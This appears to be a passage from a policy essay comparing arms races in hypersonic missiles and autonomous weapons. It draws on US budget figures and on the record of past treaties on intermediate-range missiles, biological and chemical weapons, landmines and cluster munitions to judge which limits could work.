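American officials often justify their programmes by pointing to rivals. The US commission on AI warned in 2021 that the country could lose its military advantage within a decade unless its armed forces adopted AI faster. The same year General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, called China's orbital glider test a "near Sputnik moment". According to Defense One (2026), the Pentagon presented Replicator, a 2023 programme to field large numbers of cheap drones, as a counter to China. Sayler also attributes American interest in hypersonic weapons partly to Russian and Chinese progress.

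Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2027, about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received for 2026. Much of the apparent increase may be a change in accounting, because a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought together all the department's work on uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance. Much of the money would also buy drones that people control. Still, the Pentagon's acting budget chief called the request the largest investment in drone and counter-drone warfare in US history, DefenseScoop (2026) reported.

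Spending on hypersonic missiles is less steady, as the fall in the 2026 request showed. For 2027, the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) gives a total of $37.9 billion, but this includes defences against hypersonic missiles, so it can't be compared with the earlier figures. The three main American missile programmes account for $5.4 billion of it. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to cut the Navy's purchase from 12 missiles to six, citing an unjustified increase in cost.

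According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency*, the US Army intends to buy 4,500 of its Dark Eagle gliders by 2031 for $10.1 billion. That is about $2.2 million each, but the missile now costs roughly $39 million, so at today's price the money would buy about 260. The Army may never get close to 4,500, but a cautious Russian or Chinese planner could hardly ignore the plan. Liang also reports that the Air Force has stopped publishing how many hypersonic missiles it plans to buy, which will make it harder for rivals to rule out the worst case.

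The United States may also be moving towards a nuclear glider. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Hypersonic Nuclear Weapon Is Already On its Way* cites budget documents that describe a study of "non-ballistic" designs for a new intercontinental missile re-entry vehicle. The association interprets these designs as gliders. If it is right, the United States will be following Russia and China after years of developing only conventional hypersonic weapons.

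There are other causes too. Ukraine and Russia automated their drones largely to overcome jamming, and Russia justified Avangard as an answer to American missile defences, not American gliders. Most of the budget evidence is American, because China and Russia publish much less. The evidence supports calling the competition in autonomous weapons an arms race. The term fits hypersonic missiles less well, since American spending has fallen as well as risen and the three countries want the missiles for different purposes.

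### The cost of slowing down first

Opponents of restraint argue that a country that slows down alone lets its rivals take the lead. In the example, that country gets 1 instead of 2. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the country needs the same weapon as its rival.

The argument is weak for American hypersonic missiles. Lee, in *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control*, calls concern about a hypersonic "gap" misplaced, because the weapons are expensive and offer few benefits to a country that is already dominant. Lee cites an estimate of $106 million for each Army missile, compared with a little over $1 million for a cruise missile. Even at the more recent price of $39 million, the Army could buy dozens of cruise missiles for the price of one hypersonic missile. A country also does not need hypersonic gliders to defend itself against them, since one glider cannot shoot down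 another.

The argument is stronger for autonomy. If jamming cuts the link between drones and their operators, an army that insists on human control of every attack may lose to one that does not. Ukraine could hardly accept that rule if Russia rejected it. But a country could give up particular missions, such as following missile submarines, without giving up autonomy on the battlefield.

A country could also limit the loss by pausing for a fixed time. If it stops building for one year out of ten and its rival ignores the pause, it gets 1 for that year and 2 for the other nine, an average of 1.9, compared with 2 if it had built throughout. If the rival joins and neither builds for all ten years, the country gets an average of 3. Pausing is therefore better than building from the start if the rival has more than about a 9 per cent chance of joining. This assumes that the country can restart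 quickly, which is less likely once engineers have left and factories have closed.

A country's lead in a new weapon can also be short. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles with several warheads that could each strike a different target. American negotiators offered to ban such missiles if the Soviet Union accepted inspections on its territory, which it refused. Soviet negotiators offered a ban that still allowed testing, which would have let them catch up. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the warheads on each missile. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was deploying its own missiles with multiple warheads. One attacking missile could now threaten several enemy missiles in their silos, which made striking first more attractive to both sides.

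A flight-test ban on hypersonic missiles faces a similar obstacle, since a country that is behind will want to test before it stops.

### What happened to earlier limits

The INF Treaty shows that strict checks can work. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American intelligence later found that Russia was violating the treaty. The United States formally accused Russia in 2014, but Russia did not stop, and the United States left the treaty because of the violation.

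Such checks have usually involved only two countries, equally worried about each other. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 arms-control agreements out of 100 for the strength of their verification. The first START treaty scored 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54, while the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. They attribute the high scores more to the balance between the two parties than to how dangerous the weapons were. The scores depend on how the researchers weighted access, automatic inspections and other features, and they measure the treaties' provisions rather than countries' compliance.

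The Biological Weapons Convention also shows how long cheating can last without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme until the early 1990s. A treaty can still work without formal checks if countries do not much want the weapon. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections, and no country is known to have fielded weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armed forces gave up little, because the protocol lets them use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

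Chemical weapons are a harder test because they are useful in war. Even the threat of gas makes soldiers fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim. Most countries have still refrained from using them on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to horror at the injuries and fear of retaliation. Germany did not use gas in the Second World War against enemies that could respond in kind, and Bashar al-Assad used it in Syria against people who could not. The 1993 convention added inspections, and by 2023 inspectors had confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stocks.

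The record on landmines is evidence against relying on detailed rules for how a weapon is used. A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons allowed mines near towns if soldiers marked the minefields or if a military target was close by. Many armies ignored it, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. In 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty that banned anti-personnel mines outright. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave. They had kept the ban for years but were unwilling to keep it indefinitely beside a rival that had never accepted it.

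In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) studied 128 agreements and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight of any kind. Countries concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

### What makes a weapon controllable

Scharre and Lamberth use the historical record to explain why some limits last. Countries want to restrict a weapon when it seems more horrible or destabilising than useful, and Scharre and Lamberth consider its military value the most important factor. Countries succeed when the rule is clear, they can obey it in war and see whether others are obeying it, and few countries have to agree.

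On these criteria, limits on hypersonic missiles are feasible, but there is little demand for them. Only a few countries have the missiles, their tests are visible, and a cap on numbers applies in peacetime, when rules are easier to keep. But a conventional glider causes no unusual injury, so the public has little reason to find it more horrible than other missiles. The case against it rests on the danger of nuclear escalation, which governments have accepted from ballistic missiles for decades. Supporters of the rule would also have to explain why it forbids gliders but allows steerable warheads.

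Many people find the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill repellent, and most governments say they want rules on autonomous weapons. But the weapons are useful, many countries can build them, and compliance is hard to check. The line between permitted and prohibited weapons is also unclear. Scharre and Lamberth observe that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas".

A narrow prohibition would work better than a general one. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is easy to understand and lets armed forces keep their missile defences. A ban on autonomous attacks against missile submarines is also clear, and only a few countries would need to accept it. By contrast, the limits on area, duration and number of attacks under discussion in Geneva resemble the old rules on marking minefields, because armies have to apply them during battle, when the temptation to break them is strongest.

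Scharre and Lamberth also find that whether an agreement is legally binding has little bearing on whether countries obey it. This makes the Geneva dispute over a binding protocol look less important than the choice of rules. But a treaty could still change how governments that care about their legal reputation train and equip their forces.

The criteria have a weakness when used to forecast, because Scharre and Lamberth drew them from the same cases they explain, and they concede that a weapon's value is often unclear until a war. Countries may have kept the ban on blinding lasers because the lasers had little value, or the ban may have stopped armed forces from discovering their value. A confident prediction that nobody will limit autonomous weapons would have the same problem.

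### Armed groups and small states

An agreement between the United States, Russia and China would not cover many possible users of autonomous weapons. Kallenborn writes that building a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built paintball guns that find and shoot targets by themselves. An armed group could add similar software to a commercial drone. Inspectors at military bases would never see the drone, and the group would ignore a treaty it had not signed.

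Governments could still make such attacks harder by controlling explosives and military components, and by prosecuting people who build the weapons. A wider treaty could require these measures, as the landmine ban requires its members to punish violations. For a treaty without the major powers, Wan, Tefera and colleagues recommend the method that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Supporters agreed on the goal in advance, set a two-year deadline and allowed voting, so that no country had a veto. The ban has 111 signatories, but Russia and Ukraine did not sign it, and both have used the weapons in their war.

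Armed groups are unlikely to build long-range gliders, so hypersonic missiles will probably spread mainly among states. Lee thinks this spread may be more dangerous than competition among the powers that already have the missiles.

Small states can also affect the nuclear balance between larger ones. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a radar at Armavir, near the Black Sea, that gives Russia early warning of a nuclear attack. An agreement between the United States and Russia not to attack such radars would not have bound Ukraine. If Russia had believed that the United States chose the target, it might have treated the strike as an American one.
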